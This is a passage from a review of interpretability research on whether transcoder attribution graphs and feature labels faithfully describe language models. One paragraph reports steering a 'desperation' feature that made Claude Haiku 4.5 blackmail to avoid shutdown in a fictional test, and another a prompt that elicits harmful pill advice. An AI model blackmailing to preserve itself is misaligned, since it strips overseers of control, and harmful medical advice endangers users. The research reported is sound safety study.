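The Copenhagen prompt shows how hard it can be to separate the two. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced the seven-step path of Copenhagen features in the per-layer transcoder (PLT) graph to features in layer 1.

Ameisen and colleagues have good reasons for wanting one feature in place of seven near-copies. A person has only one feature to interpret and doesn't have to group the copies by hand. A long chain is also easily broken, because the path ends at an error node if the dictionary lacks a feature for just one of the seven steps.

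But in the PLT graph, some of the Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and from then on the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened each other. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues say that the CLT is unfaithful here to the extent that the original model has these interactions. We don't know whether it does, because the PLTs also only imitate the model.

Lange and colleagues suggest identifying real intermediate steps by comparing the directions that layers write along. If an early layer and a later one write along the same direction, as in going from Copenhagen to Copenhagen, the later layer may just be amplifying. The early layer's output counts as a real intermediate step if it lies in a largely unrelated direction that the later layer reads and turns into something new, as in going from Copenhagen to Denmark.

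They also propose a causal test, cutting the connection between the two layers. If the behaviour persists, the layers were contributing in parallel and one feature can represent both. This test seems too strict for some chains. Each Copenhagen feature may get its input from the one before, so cutting any link could weaken all the later ones, even though a reader loses little by seeing them as one feature.

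### Two accounts of the MIT licence

The choice between a CLT and PLTs can also change the whole explanation. Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT licence, a short legal text found in many software projects. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell" with a probability of almost 100%. Lange and colleagues asked whether it was simply reciting the licence from memory.

With PLTs, two groups of late features lead to the answer. One promotes every form of the word, including "sold" and "selling". The other is active in lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more verbs of that form. Together they pick out "sell". Some direct connections also come from words specific to the licence, and these may be the memorised part. On this account, the model always uses its general grammar, and memory adds a correction.

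According to the CLT graph, the model looks the answer up. The researchers found a feature for "say sell" and another that is active on the commas in the list, but no counterpart to the verb-list features. The two features they found get most of their input from features in the first two layers, which either identify single tokens or are active nearly everywhere.

The researchers then checked that the verb-list features were real. They had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The features were active where expected in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of those without. Steering the features negatively, at a strength of 0.7, changed the model's prediction from "sell" to "selling". In a made-up licence with a similar list, the steering shifted the predictions towards words like "publishing" and "printing".

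The made-up licence is the best evidence for the PLT account, because the model can't have memorised it. It shows that Gemma has some general mechanism for verb forms that these features can influence. It is weaker evidence about the real licence, where the same mechanism could be active without being needed. Lange and colleagues admit they can't be sure which account is right. The model may instead be looking up the answer, in which case the PLTs have added steps the model doesn't take.

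One commenter thought the example showed only that this particular CLT had missed a feature. Lange and colleagues replied that the loss encourages CLTs to miss middle-layer features, and that they were working on more cases. The summary of the later conference version still describes the evidence from real language models as preliminary.

### Would new inputs settle it?

Another commenter asked for inputs on which the toy CLT gives the wrong output. No binary input works, because the CLT gives the right output on all 16, but the network can also take other numbers as input.

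For example, set a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1. Then e = ReLU(2 + 1 − 1) = 2 and the other three neurons are 0, so i = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1. The network answers "true" although c and d are equal. A trace that runs through e and g predicts this mistake, because one large value is enough to push the sum above 1. A list of the four correct combinations gives no reason to expect it. The CLT might still happen to output 1 here, depending on the weights it learned, but a person reading its trace would be surprised.

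Lange and colleagues liked the idea of such tests and suggested trying them in real models too, but they didn't accept that passing them would be enough, for the same reason as with the two ways of multiplying. Another objection was that a single layer could compute this function, so a one-step account might be harmless. Lange and colleagues replied that the real network takes two steps, and that a CLT is meant to show how the network solves the task.

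### Per-layer transcoders can be wrong too

PLTs can go wrong within a single layer, though *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a reason to hope that they are the safer choice. A PLT has to match the model's true state after every layer. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to match each other's memory after every step would probably be the same algorithm.

Olah's example is a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

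$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j)+\text{ReLU}(-x_j)$$

Trained on random sparse lists, a transcoder finds almost exactly these units. Olah then made one list, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the data. The transcoder learned a new feature that recognises this list and writes out the whole answer, whereas the original layer processes the list like any other. The transcoder memorised the list because one active feature incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than three, which is the same reason as in the Boolean network. Olah found that such features appear when the data repeats an example and training rewards sparsity.

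The mistake doesn't affect the output on the repeated list, but it does when the input changes slightly. Suppose the memorised feature adds ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) to each of the first three outputs. On the repeated list this gives (1, 1, 1), which is correct. If x₁ drops to 0.9, the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), but the real layer gives (0.9, 1, 1).

This may matter for the MIT licence, which is the kind of text that appears many times in training data. A transcoder could have memorised it whether or not Gemma did, and the CLT's account would then describe the transcoder's memory. However, Lange and colleagues also mention that CLTs do badly on memorised sequences. They can't explain this, and it doesn't fit very well with the idea that the transcoder memorised the licence.

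In larger tests too, a transcoder can reconstruct an MLP's output accurately without closely matching its true features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a testbed in which researchers know the true features of an MLP. Transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output with an error of only 1%, but the average cosine similarity between their output directions and the true ones was 0.709, or an angle of about 45 degrees. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse, with an average similarity of 0.465.

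In a trained language model, researchers can compare how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to tiny changes in the input. The Jacobian is a table of these responses, with one entry for each pair of input and output numbers. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the two Jacobians for PLTs on Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all the agreement came from features that closely copy a single neuron. The other features alone had a similarity of about 0.05.

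A score of 0.3 is less bad than it sounds, because a perfect score is out of reach. A transcoder with 50 active features can respond in at most 50 independent directions. If the real MLP responded equally strongly in 1,000 directions, even the best such transcoder would score only √(50/1,000), or about 0.22. Real MLPs don't respond equally in all directions, so the limit is higher in practice. The gap between the two groups of features is more worrying than the low score, because both groups are subject to the same kind of limit.

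Shabalin and Piotrowski also looked at two public CLTs. The less a feature resembled any neuron, the larger the share of its output that went to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful. The evidence is indirect, because a model could also compute a real feature with many neurons. *fmxcoders* reports a related problem in crosscoders, which are dictionaries trained on several layers together. The crosscoders' decoder weights were spread evenly over the layers, but only one or two layers effectively drove each feature. Decoder weights may therefore be a poor guide to where a model computes something.

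Both kinds of transcoder may misdescribe how models add. Transcoders find "lookup table" features such as "_6 + _9", but according to the joint report by Lindsey and colleagues, other research suggests that models place numbers along a kind of helix and add them with trigonometric operations. The earlier argument for a lookup step applies only to units that sum their inputs and compare the total with a threshold. Transcoder features have to work that way, but a layer of the original model can combine many neurons to do something else, so the argument doesn't settle whether the model itself uses a lookup step.

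### Training for the right steps

Lange and colleagues' preferred remedy is to have the penalty add up each layer's decoder length. A feature that writes to four layers would then have a length of 4 instead of 2. They had not tested this, but a commenter who tried it on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little difference in how active features were distributed across layers.

The formula suggests that this is because the change has a real effect only when activations are small. In the example above, the penalty on the shortcut's single feature rises only from tanh(2) ≈ 0.96 to tanh(4) ≈ 1.00, still far below the 3.05 for four separate features. If c times the activation is 0.1, the total penalty for four features is 0.40, and the single feature's penalty rises from 0.20 to 0.38, which removes nearly all of its advantage. The commenter also found that the new penalty made c harder to set.

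Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. With a limit of five, a model with 80 layers would need about 400 sets of decoder vectors instead of more than 3,000, so training would also take much less compute. This would prevent the longest jumps, but not the shortcut in the Boolean network, which covers only two layers. Lange and colleagues also considered penalising CLTs for having many more active features in some layers than in others, but this could produce spurious features in layers that do very little.

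Olah suggests training the transcoder to match the Jacobian as well as the output. Computing the full Jacobian would be too expensive, so the method compares the two responses to random small changes $v$:

$$\left\|J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\right\|^2$$

In the absolute-value example, this penalty removed the memorised feature, although some of the remaining features were slightly off. It should also penalise the shortcut in the Boolean network, where i rises by 1 when e rises by 1 (with g at 1), because nothing in the CLT's second layer responds to e. However, it would also discourage a CLT from merging repeated steps, and merging them is the main reason to use a CLT.

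Olah warns that a transcoder might learn to imitate the right responses with features that have large weights but are barely active. Olah also warns that matching the MLP's responses perfectly may not be desirable, because in superposition each neuron serves several features, and some of the responses are side effects of this sharing.

Shabalin and Piotrowski started each transcoder feature's encoder in the direction of a real neuron. After training, 92% of the features still resembled a neuron on the input side, compared with 11% with the usual random start. When they also rewarded features for combining a few neurons, the Jacobian match was better than with ordinary training, and reconstruction was only slightly worse.

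In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues replace features with units that, when active, apply a whole matrix to the residual stream instead of adding a fixed vector. In the 18-layer model, these units matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders with the same number of active units. Transcoders also seemed to become less faithful as they got larger. But a matrix has no fixed output direction to label, so researchers also need SAEs to describe its inputs and outputs. The resulting graphs are harder to handle, and many of their edges pass through units that respond to words like "is" and have an unclear role.

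Most CLTs are still trained to minimise reconstruction error. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) tried to optimise the replacement score directly in *CLT-Forge*, a public library for training CLTs, but the results were unstable and noisy. Even a stable version would not have corrected the unfaithful CLT in the Boolean network example, because that CLT has no reconstruction error and so already has a perfect replacement score.

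## Do the names given to features match what the features do?

A graph explains a model's answer only once someone has named its nodes. If a name such as "say D_" is wrong, the explanation is false even if every edge is correct.

### How features get their names

Researchers usually infer a feature's meaning from the examples that activate it most and the tokens it promotes, which they find by multiplying its decoder vector by the model's final matrix. Ameisen and colleagues found features easiest to name near the model's input and output. Many features in early layers respond to a single word or a few related ones, and many in late layers promote a single token. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and take more work to name.

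Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so language models also write labels. One model reads a feature's top examples and proposes a description. A second model can then use only the description to predict how active the feature will be on other text, and the accuracy of those predictions is the label's score. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automated labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

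The examples that activate a feature most strongly are a small and extreme sample of what it responds to. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats a label as weakly supported if it is based only on selected examples. A better label also predicts where the feature will be active in unseen text, including similar text where it should be inactive. *SAGE* (2025) notes that labels written in a single pass often are not tested this way and fail to capture features with several meanings.

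But a label that passes this check describes only when a feature is active, and a trace must also show what the feature causes.

### Two features for green

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic described two features that looked almost the same. When they asked a model "What is the color of grass?" and it answered "Green", both features were active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Both had top examples from computer code about the colour green, and both promoted only tokens related to green. Anyone working from this evidence would name both features "green", and might well merge them into one supernode.

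Inhibiting one of two "green" features changed the answer to "Red", but inhibiting the other changed nothing. The feature with no effect mostly fed later features for hex codes, which programmers use to specify colours. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green instead, inhibiting this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. The name "green" fits both features, but it is too vague to show that one helps to name the colour and the other helps to write its code.

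### Virtual weights and interference

The researchers told the two features apart by looking at what each one feeds. The strength of the fixed, direct connection between two features is their virtual weight. For a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer $\ell_t$ of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), it is

$$V_{st} = \left(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} W_{dec,s}^{\ell}\right)\cdot W_{enc,t}$$

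The sum adds up everything the source writes before the target reads, but leaves out connections that run through attention.

A large virtual weight doesn't always mean an important connection. Because features overlap in the residual stream, two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, which is another form of interference. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest virtual weights of a "say a game name" feature in the 18-layer model connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

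Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found a clear case of interference in a one-layer model that they had trained on ordinary text and code. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output favours the word fragment "utions". But "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight connects a token to an output without passing through any transcoder feature, so the interference is in the model itself and would remain even if the features were perfect.

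Turner and colleagues found helpful and harmful weights of every size across the whole model. Removing the 70% of weights with the least estimated effect on the model's predictions raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3.

To filter out interference, Ameisen and colleagues take into account how strongly two features are active together. They call their measure target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

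$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the source and target activations, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over a large sample of text. The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on tokens where the target is more active. Suppose the virtual weight is 0.5 and the target is active on only two tokens, with activations of 1 and 3. If the source's activation is 2 on both, the fraction is (1 × 2 + 3 × 2)/(1 + 3) = 2, and TWERA is 1.0. If two features are never active together, their TWERA is 0, even if their virtual weight is 5.

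TWERA also has weaknesses. It gives some pairs of features a high value despite a tiny virtual weight, because the two are often active together. It is also bad at finding inhibition, because when one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together.

### Can downstream connections identify the right feature?

Anthropic tested this on ten groups of three to five look-alike features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features by how likely each was to be the causal one. If the causal feature is ranked $r$ out of $n$, its normalised rank is $(r-1)/(n-1)$, which is 0 for first place and 1 for last. Random guessing would average 0.5.

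| Information about each feature | Average normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Examples and downstream features, ranked by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Using examples and promoted tokens, the usual basis for names, to pick out the causal feature was hardly better than guessing. Adding downstream features improved the rank from 0.446 to 0.355, which in a group of four would move the causal feature from an average place of 2.3 to 2.1. The researchers present the result as preliminary. They tested only ten groups and chose features that were hard to tell apart, so ordinary labels may do better elsewhere.

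The same problem can affect safety work. The researchers found several features related to desperation and steered Claude Haiku 4.5 with each one in a fictional scenario where an AI could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model normally refuses to blackmail, but steering one of the features made it do so, while steering the others did not. Judging by their downstream connections, the other features were about discussing desperation, and only this one was about acting on it. An auditor who chose a feature by its name could easily have monitored the wrong one.

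Researchers can also base names on effects from the start. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026), they give a model that accepts images an empty image, activate one feature, and ask the model to describe what it sees. Combining this evidence with the images that activate the feature most improved the labels on four measures. For text, *SAEExplainer* (2026) scores a label on both the inputs that activate the feature and the feature's effect on the output.

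### Mistakes in arithmetic

Addition is a rare case where researchers can check feature labels thoroughly. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so Ameisen and colleagues could plot a feature's activity on all of them. The plots revealed many mistakes in the labels they had written from text examples.

In one case, researchers mistook a "_6 + _9" lookup feature for one that detects sums ending in 5. The mistake is understandable, since the next number in the feature's examples usually ends in 5. But a true "sum ends in 5" feature would also be active on 7 + 8, and the lookup feature is not. With the wrong name, the trace would seem to go straight from the digits to their sum, and the explanation would leave out the lookup step, even though the edges were the same.

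Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble telling apart features for approximate size at different scales. Sometimes a feature seemed to respond only to certain numbers because those numbers were common in the text. They expect labels to be worse for subjects such as refusal, where there may be dozens of similar features and no complete set of inputs to check them on.

### Features that are too narrow or have holes

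A label can also be too general. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active on only some of the prompts, so it must stand for something narrower than its label, perhaps one kind of context in which the word comes next. This is called feature splitting. It seems to get worse as dictionaries grow, so a larger dictionary may reconstruct the model better but have features that are less like the concepts people want to read about.

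In a related problem called feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for US cities and another for New York. Both should be active on a text about New York. But if the New York feature's decoder vector also includes the direction for "US city", that feature can represent both concepts alone, which lowers the sparsity penalty. Training can therefore leave the general feature inactive on texts about New York, so that it means something like "US cities except New York".

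The feature's top examples would all be US cities and would not reveal the exceptions. It would be missing from a trace about New York, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the model had not used the fact that New York is in the United States. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports that changing the size or sparsity of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not solve the problem.

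Bal also found features that seem to match a concept but are never active when it is present. In a small synthetic network with known concepts, Bal counted a concept as recovered if some SAE feature's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. In a badly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matching features were never active when their concept was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one.

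One cause is superposition in which two concepts point in opposite directions. A measure that ignores the sign may then match one concept to the other's feature. That feature is inactive when the first concept is present, so ablating it has no effect, but steering along its direction still works. In a published SAE for GPT-2 small, only one of seven matched features was inactive in this way, and seven is too few to tell how common the problem is in real models.

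### What grouping adds and hides

Supernodes partly make up for feature splitting. If several narrow features each contribute to the output "during", none of them describes the mechanism well alone, and a supernode named "say during" may describe it better. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a supernode to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction.

But they also call the process "inherently somewhat subjective" and say it probably loses information. They did not measure whether their groups are coherent, and left readers to judge that. One group in the Michael Jordan graph includes a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". Including it is reasonable, because only its response to Jordan matters on that prompt. But the name then describes the feature's role in that one answer, and may be wrong for another.

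Grouping features by hand also makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism is general. The diagrams for two prompts can each have a "say during" box with different features inside, and a reader who sees only the boxes would assume, perhaps wrongly, that the mechanism is the same. Researchers also choose the groups to suit the claim they want to make, so two careful people could draw different diagrams from one graph.

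### Automatic names and groups

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that a researcher takes one to two hours to annotate a full graph. They instead had GPT-5 mini read descriptions of the features and sort them into named groups.

They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a group's description and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the group. It was right 67% of the time for human groups and 81–83% of the time for automatic groups of similar size, compared with 10% for guessing. This shows that the automatic groups are coherent, but a coherent group may have no effect on the traced model's answer.

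Patel and colleagues therefore also tested questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model first has to identify Texas. They found a group of features for the intermediate place in 97 of 100 graphs. Switching the group off lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its activity raised that probability. On arithmetic, however, the automatic labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

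Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, ran a harder causal test. They named features based on their activity on several prompts written for the purpose. In the Dallas graph, one feature was active on "is", which suggests little about what it does. Across the other prompts, it was active on various small words just before "capital", so they named it "Say (capital)". They then suppressed the groups of features for one state, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model gave the other state's capital.

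It did so for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. Random features from the same layers succeeded in 0.7% of cases, and the features with the most influence in the graph succeeded in 4.2%. The groups therefore capture information about meaning that influence alone does not. In a smaller set of swaps with Dallas as the target, the automatic groups worked for 40 of 49 states and the human groups for 38.

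These are best-case figures, because for each pair Birardi and Paulo counted the swap as successful if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and they searched for a suitable steering strength. They ran a similar search for the random features. Success also varied by subject, from 77.8% for book authors to 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names.

In three of the four subjects, intervening on random features suppressed the original answer more than intervening on the named groups did, but it rarely produced the intended new answer. A weaker answer is therefore poor evidence that a group's name is accurate, since damaging unrelated features can also weaken it.

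*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups and describes neurons in Llama 3.1 8B by how much each earlier word contributes to a neuron's activity and how much the neuron contributes to each possible output. Standard labels miss distant causes and effects. Outside the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens alone did not explain a neuron's activity well.

They scored descriptions by how well a language model could use them to predict these numbers. On eight groups from the Dallas circuit, an expert's descriptions and automatic ones scored about the same on inputs (0.779 and 0.774, where 1 is perfect). The automatic ones scored much higher on outputs (0.812 against 0.648), though the automatic method could pick the best of 20 attempts for each group.

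Arora and colleagues also studied a prompt that sometimes makes the model tell a user to take all their leftover pills. The model gave harmful advice in 28% of runs. The researchers then set each automatically named group to zero.

| Group's name | Harmful advice with the group at zero |
|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% |
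| Medication safety deflection | 0% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% |

The first name fits well, since removing a safety redirect should make harmful advice more common. But removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful advice, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it, the opposite of what we would expect from these names. The researchers also think the "urgent medication reminders" group mainly helps the model follow instructions in general. All five groups affect the answer, so the method was good at finding neurons that matter here, but less reliable at naming what they do.

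### Activity is a poor guide to effect

Many studies choose features by how well their activity correlates with a behaviour. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why this can fail. Suppose a model holds two signals that are always equal, and its output depends only on the second. The first signal predicts the output perfectly, but changing it does not affect the output. No amount of ordinary text can reveal this difference, because the two signals are equal on all of it.

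The remedy is to multiply the planned change by the slope of the answer's score, much as Marks and colleagues did to find their circuits. If $H$ is the model's internal state, $F(H)$ the score of the answer and $\Delta(H)$ the planned change, the expected effect is approximately

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^{\top}\,\nabla F(H)\right]$$

where $\nabla F$ is the slope in every direction and the average is over prompts.

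Guo and colleagues compared the two approaches on four models with SAEs and eleven tasks. For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", ablating the feature that an activity-based method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration, but the overall results agree with it. Gradients correctly predicted whether the answer's score would rise or fall for 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect, compared with 17–35% for a linear prediction from activity.

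The second range is below 50% partly because the activity-based method looked only at the last token. It predicted zero for features active only on earlier tokens, which counted as wrong. Gradient estimates were also often far off for very large changes. An attribution graph also uses gradients to find important nodes, but the names of those nodes still depend mostly on activity.

Finding a feature that influences an answer is also easier than finding one that explains it. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two Gemma 3 models. They discarded features that seemed to follow the answer letter, the prompt's wording, the order of the options or the topic. Changing the remaining features shifted the models' preferences more than changing random ones, and corrected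 more wrong answers. But the answer rarely changed, and the same feature could push towards the right answer in one format and away from it in another. A name such as "wrong answer" would describe when such a feature is active, but not a consistent effect on the answer.

They also applied their filter to features chosen by an existing method for detecting false answers, and 95.5% failed. A feature fails if it scores in the top fifth on any of four measures, so about 59% would fail by chance if the measures were unrelated. The higher observed rate still suggests that many features chosen for predicting errors partly reflect how a question looks.

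In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), several AI agents searching for features found some whose activity almost perfectly separated texts with a concept from texts without it, but very few of these features could reliably steer the model's output.

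## Do different methods give the same account?

For the MIT licence, per-layer transcoders (PLTs) led to an explanation based on grammar, while a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) led to one based on memory. If both explanations had passed the same tests, those tests could not have shown which one describes the model. A test supports a trace only if rival traces would fail it, so the number of rivals matters.

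### Two circuits that fit the same behaviour

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on how the field tests its explanations, describes a very small network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X.

Suppose a researcher tests whether a circuit is sufficient by setting everything outside it to zero. The circuit with only A passes, because A alone carries X to the output. The circuit with only B also passes, and so does the circuit with both. Choosing the smallest circuit rules out the one with both units, but it gives no reason to prefer A or B, because the two are symmetric.

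Changing single units does separate them. The table gives the output of the full network and the output each circuit predicts.

| Circuit | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The circuit with both units is the only one that matches the full network in every column.

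Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could determine it uniquely. To apply this idea to explanations, the paper scores each candidate $e$ by its average error on a set of questions $q$ about the network:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[D\left(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\right)\right]$$

Here $D$ measures how far apart two answers are. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest score. Suppose X is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Half of the questions are about the ordinary output, a quarter are about the output when the researcher sets A to 1, and a quarter are about the output when the researcher sets B to 1. The A-only circuit is wrong only when B is set to 1 and X is 0, so it scores 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125. The B-only circuit also scores 0.125, and the circuit with both scores 0. If every question were about the ordinary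 output, all three would score 0.

Adding questions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. In this example, though, we knew which interventions would distinguish A from B. In a language model, a redundant pathway may matter only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it. Until someone finds those interventions, a researcher can say only that either pathway would explain the output.

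### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how common this is in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when its two inputs differ. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways, such as "a or b, but not both" or "a without b, or b without a". Méloux and colleagues counted 56 that a network of this depth could carry out.

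In one of two searches, researchers tried every possible circuit in a network and found 85 that gave the right answer on all inputs. For each circuit, they then looked for sets of logical steps that consistently described what its neurons do. They found about 536 such descriptions per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for computing XOR and searching the network for neurons that could hold the intermediate results. To test those neurons, they replaced their values with the values from a different input and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with a total of 159 possible locations in the network.

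Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit descriptions from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one location, and none had exactly one circuit description.

Some of these alternatives probably differ very little, since adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit makes another perfect circuit. But two algorithms with different intermediate steps give different accounts of how the network gets its answer, and here both passed a fairly demanding test.

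It isn't clear how far this carries over to language models. Networks had fewer valid explanations when they were trained on more logical functions at once, up to about four, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. A language model learns a huge number of tasks, which could reduce the number of valid explanations further, but it is also vastly larger. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They accept that the problem might disappear in larger models, but say that someone would have to show why.

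Attribution graphs leave researchers less room for choice than these searches do. Once researchers have trained a transcoder, its weights and the prompt determine every edge, so there is only one full graph. Researchers still make choices when they train the transcoder and when they prune the graph and group its nodes.

The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depend partly on the random numbers used to start its training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained SAEs on the same model and text and changed only those numbers. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across runs. The other features may still be right, because an SAE too small to cover every concept may cover different ones each time. But a trace can contain only the features its SAE has learned,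 so two equally good SAEs could give different traces of the same answer.

Rival explanations matter less to researchers who only want correct predictions. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where two formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. However, anyone who claims that the model really takes the steps in a trace needs evidence against the alternatives.

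### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some came out positive by chance.

The equivalent test in AI is to analyse a network with random weights. Such a network has no learned mechanism, so any explanation a method gives must come from the method itself, the data or the network's architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists reports of most of the field's main methods producing plausible explanations of random networks. These include SAEs, circuit searches and methods that match a network to an algorithm.

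The paper proposes comparing every finding with an explicit alternative. A researcher applies the same method to $B$ random versions of the network and counts how many score at least as well as the trained one:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

With 20 random networks, none of which matches the trained one, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

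The paper demonstrates the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an early language model from Google, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing. But they were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from probes on 100 random versions of BERT, because words like "excellent" already indicate the answer and random layers preserve much of that information. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, the middle layers of the trained model did beat the random versions. The comparison therefore separates what the model has learned to compute from what is already in the text.

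Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the main experiment of this kind on sparse features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of texts were the ones that activated the feature.

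The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in smaller models. The scores fell close to chance only in a separate control, where every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, so the input had no consistent structure.

Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers may pass on a sparse structure that is already in the input. If the input is $x = Dz$, where only a few entries of $z$ are active, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

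$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The result is still a sum of a few active directions, and an SAE can find them even though $W$ is untrained. The researchers also found signs that random networks can make the structure sparser.

The features did differ in one way, the range of tokens they responded to. In the trained models, this range was wider in later layers, which suggests that the features had become more abstract. In the random models, features mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores for descriptions don't show that SAEs have found learned features, not that SAEs fail to find them.

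Other researchers mostly blame the scores. One commenter in the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE...* argued that single-token features are the easiest to describe, so a dictionary full of them scores well. Anthropic had already run a similar control in 2023, on a one-layer model with random weights. Many of the features responded to single tokens, and the researchers could make little sense of the rest.

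This reply is convincing about the experiment, but it doesn't help much with traces, because most of a graph's explanation depends on the abstract features in its middle. A score that rewards single-token features gives little information about those.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomized part of the SAE instead of the model, freezing that part at its random starting values and training only the rest. These half-random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. One explanation is again that the tests are too easy. But the features themselves were mostly wrong in another test, which used artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of four leading types of SAE found only 7–9% of the true features, although the SAEs accounted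 for about 71% of the variation in the data.

Random controls would be useful for attribution graphs too. A researcher could train a transcoder on a random network, trace one of its outputs, and ask people to label the graph without telling them where it came from. If their stories were as convincing as the "DAG" one, a convincing story would be very weak evidence that a graph is faithful. Twenty random networks are enough for the statistical test.

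### Do circuits recur, and do they belong to one task?

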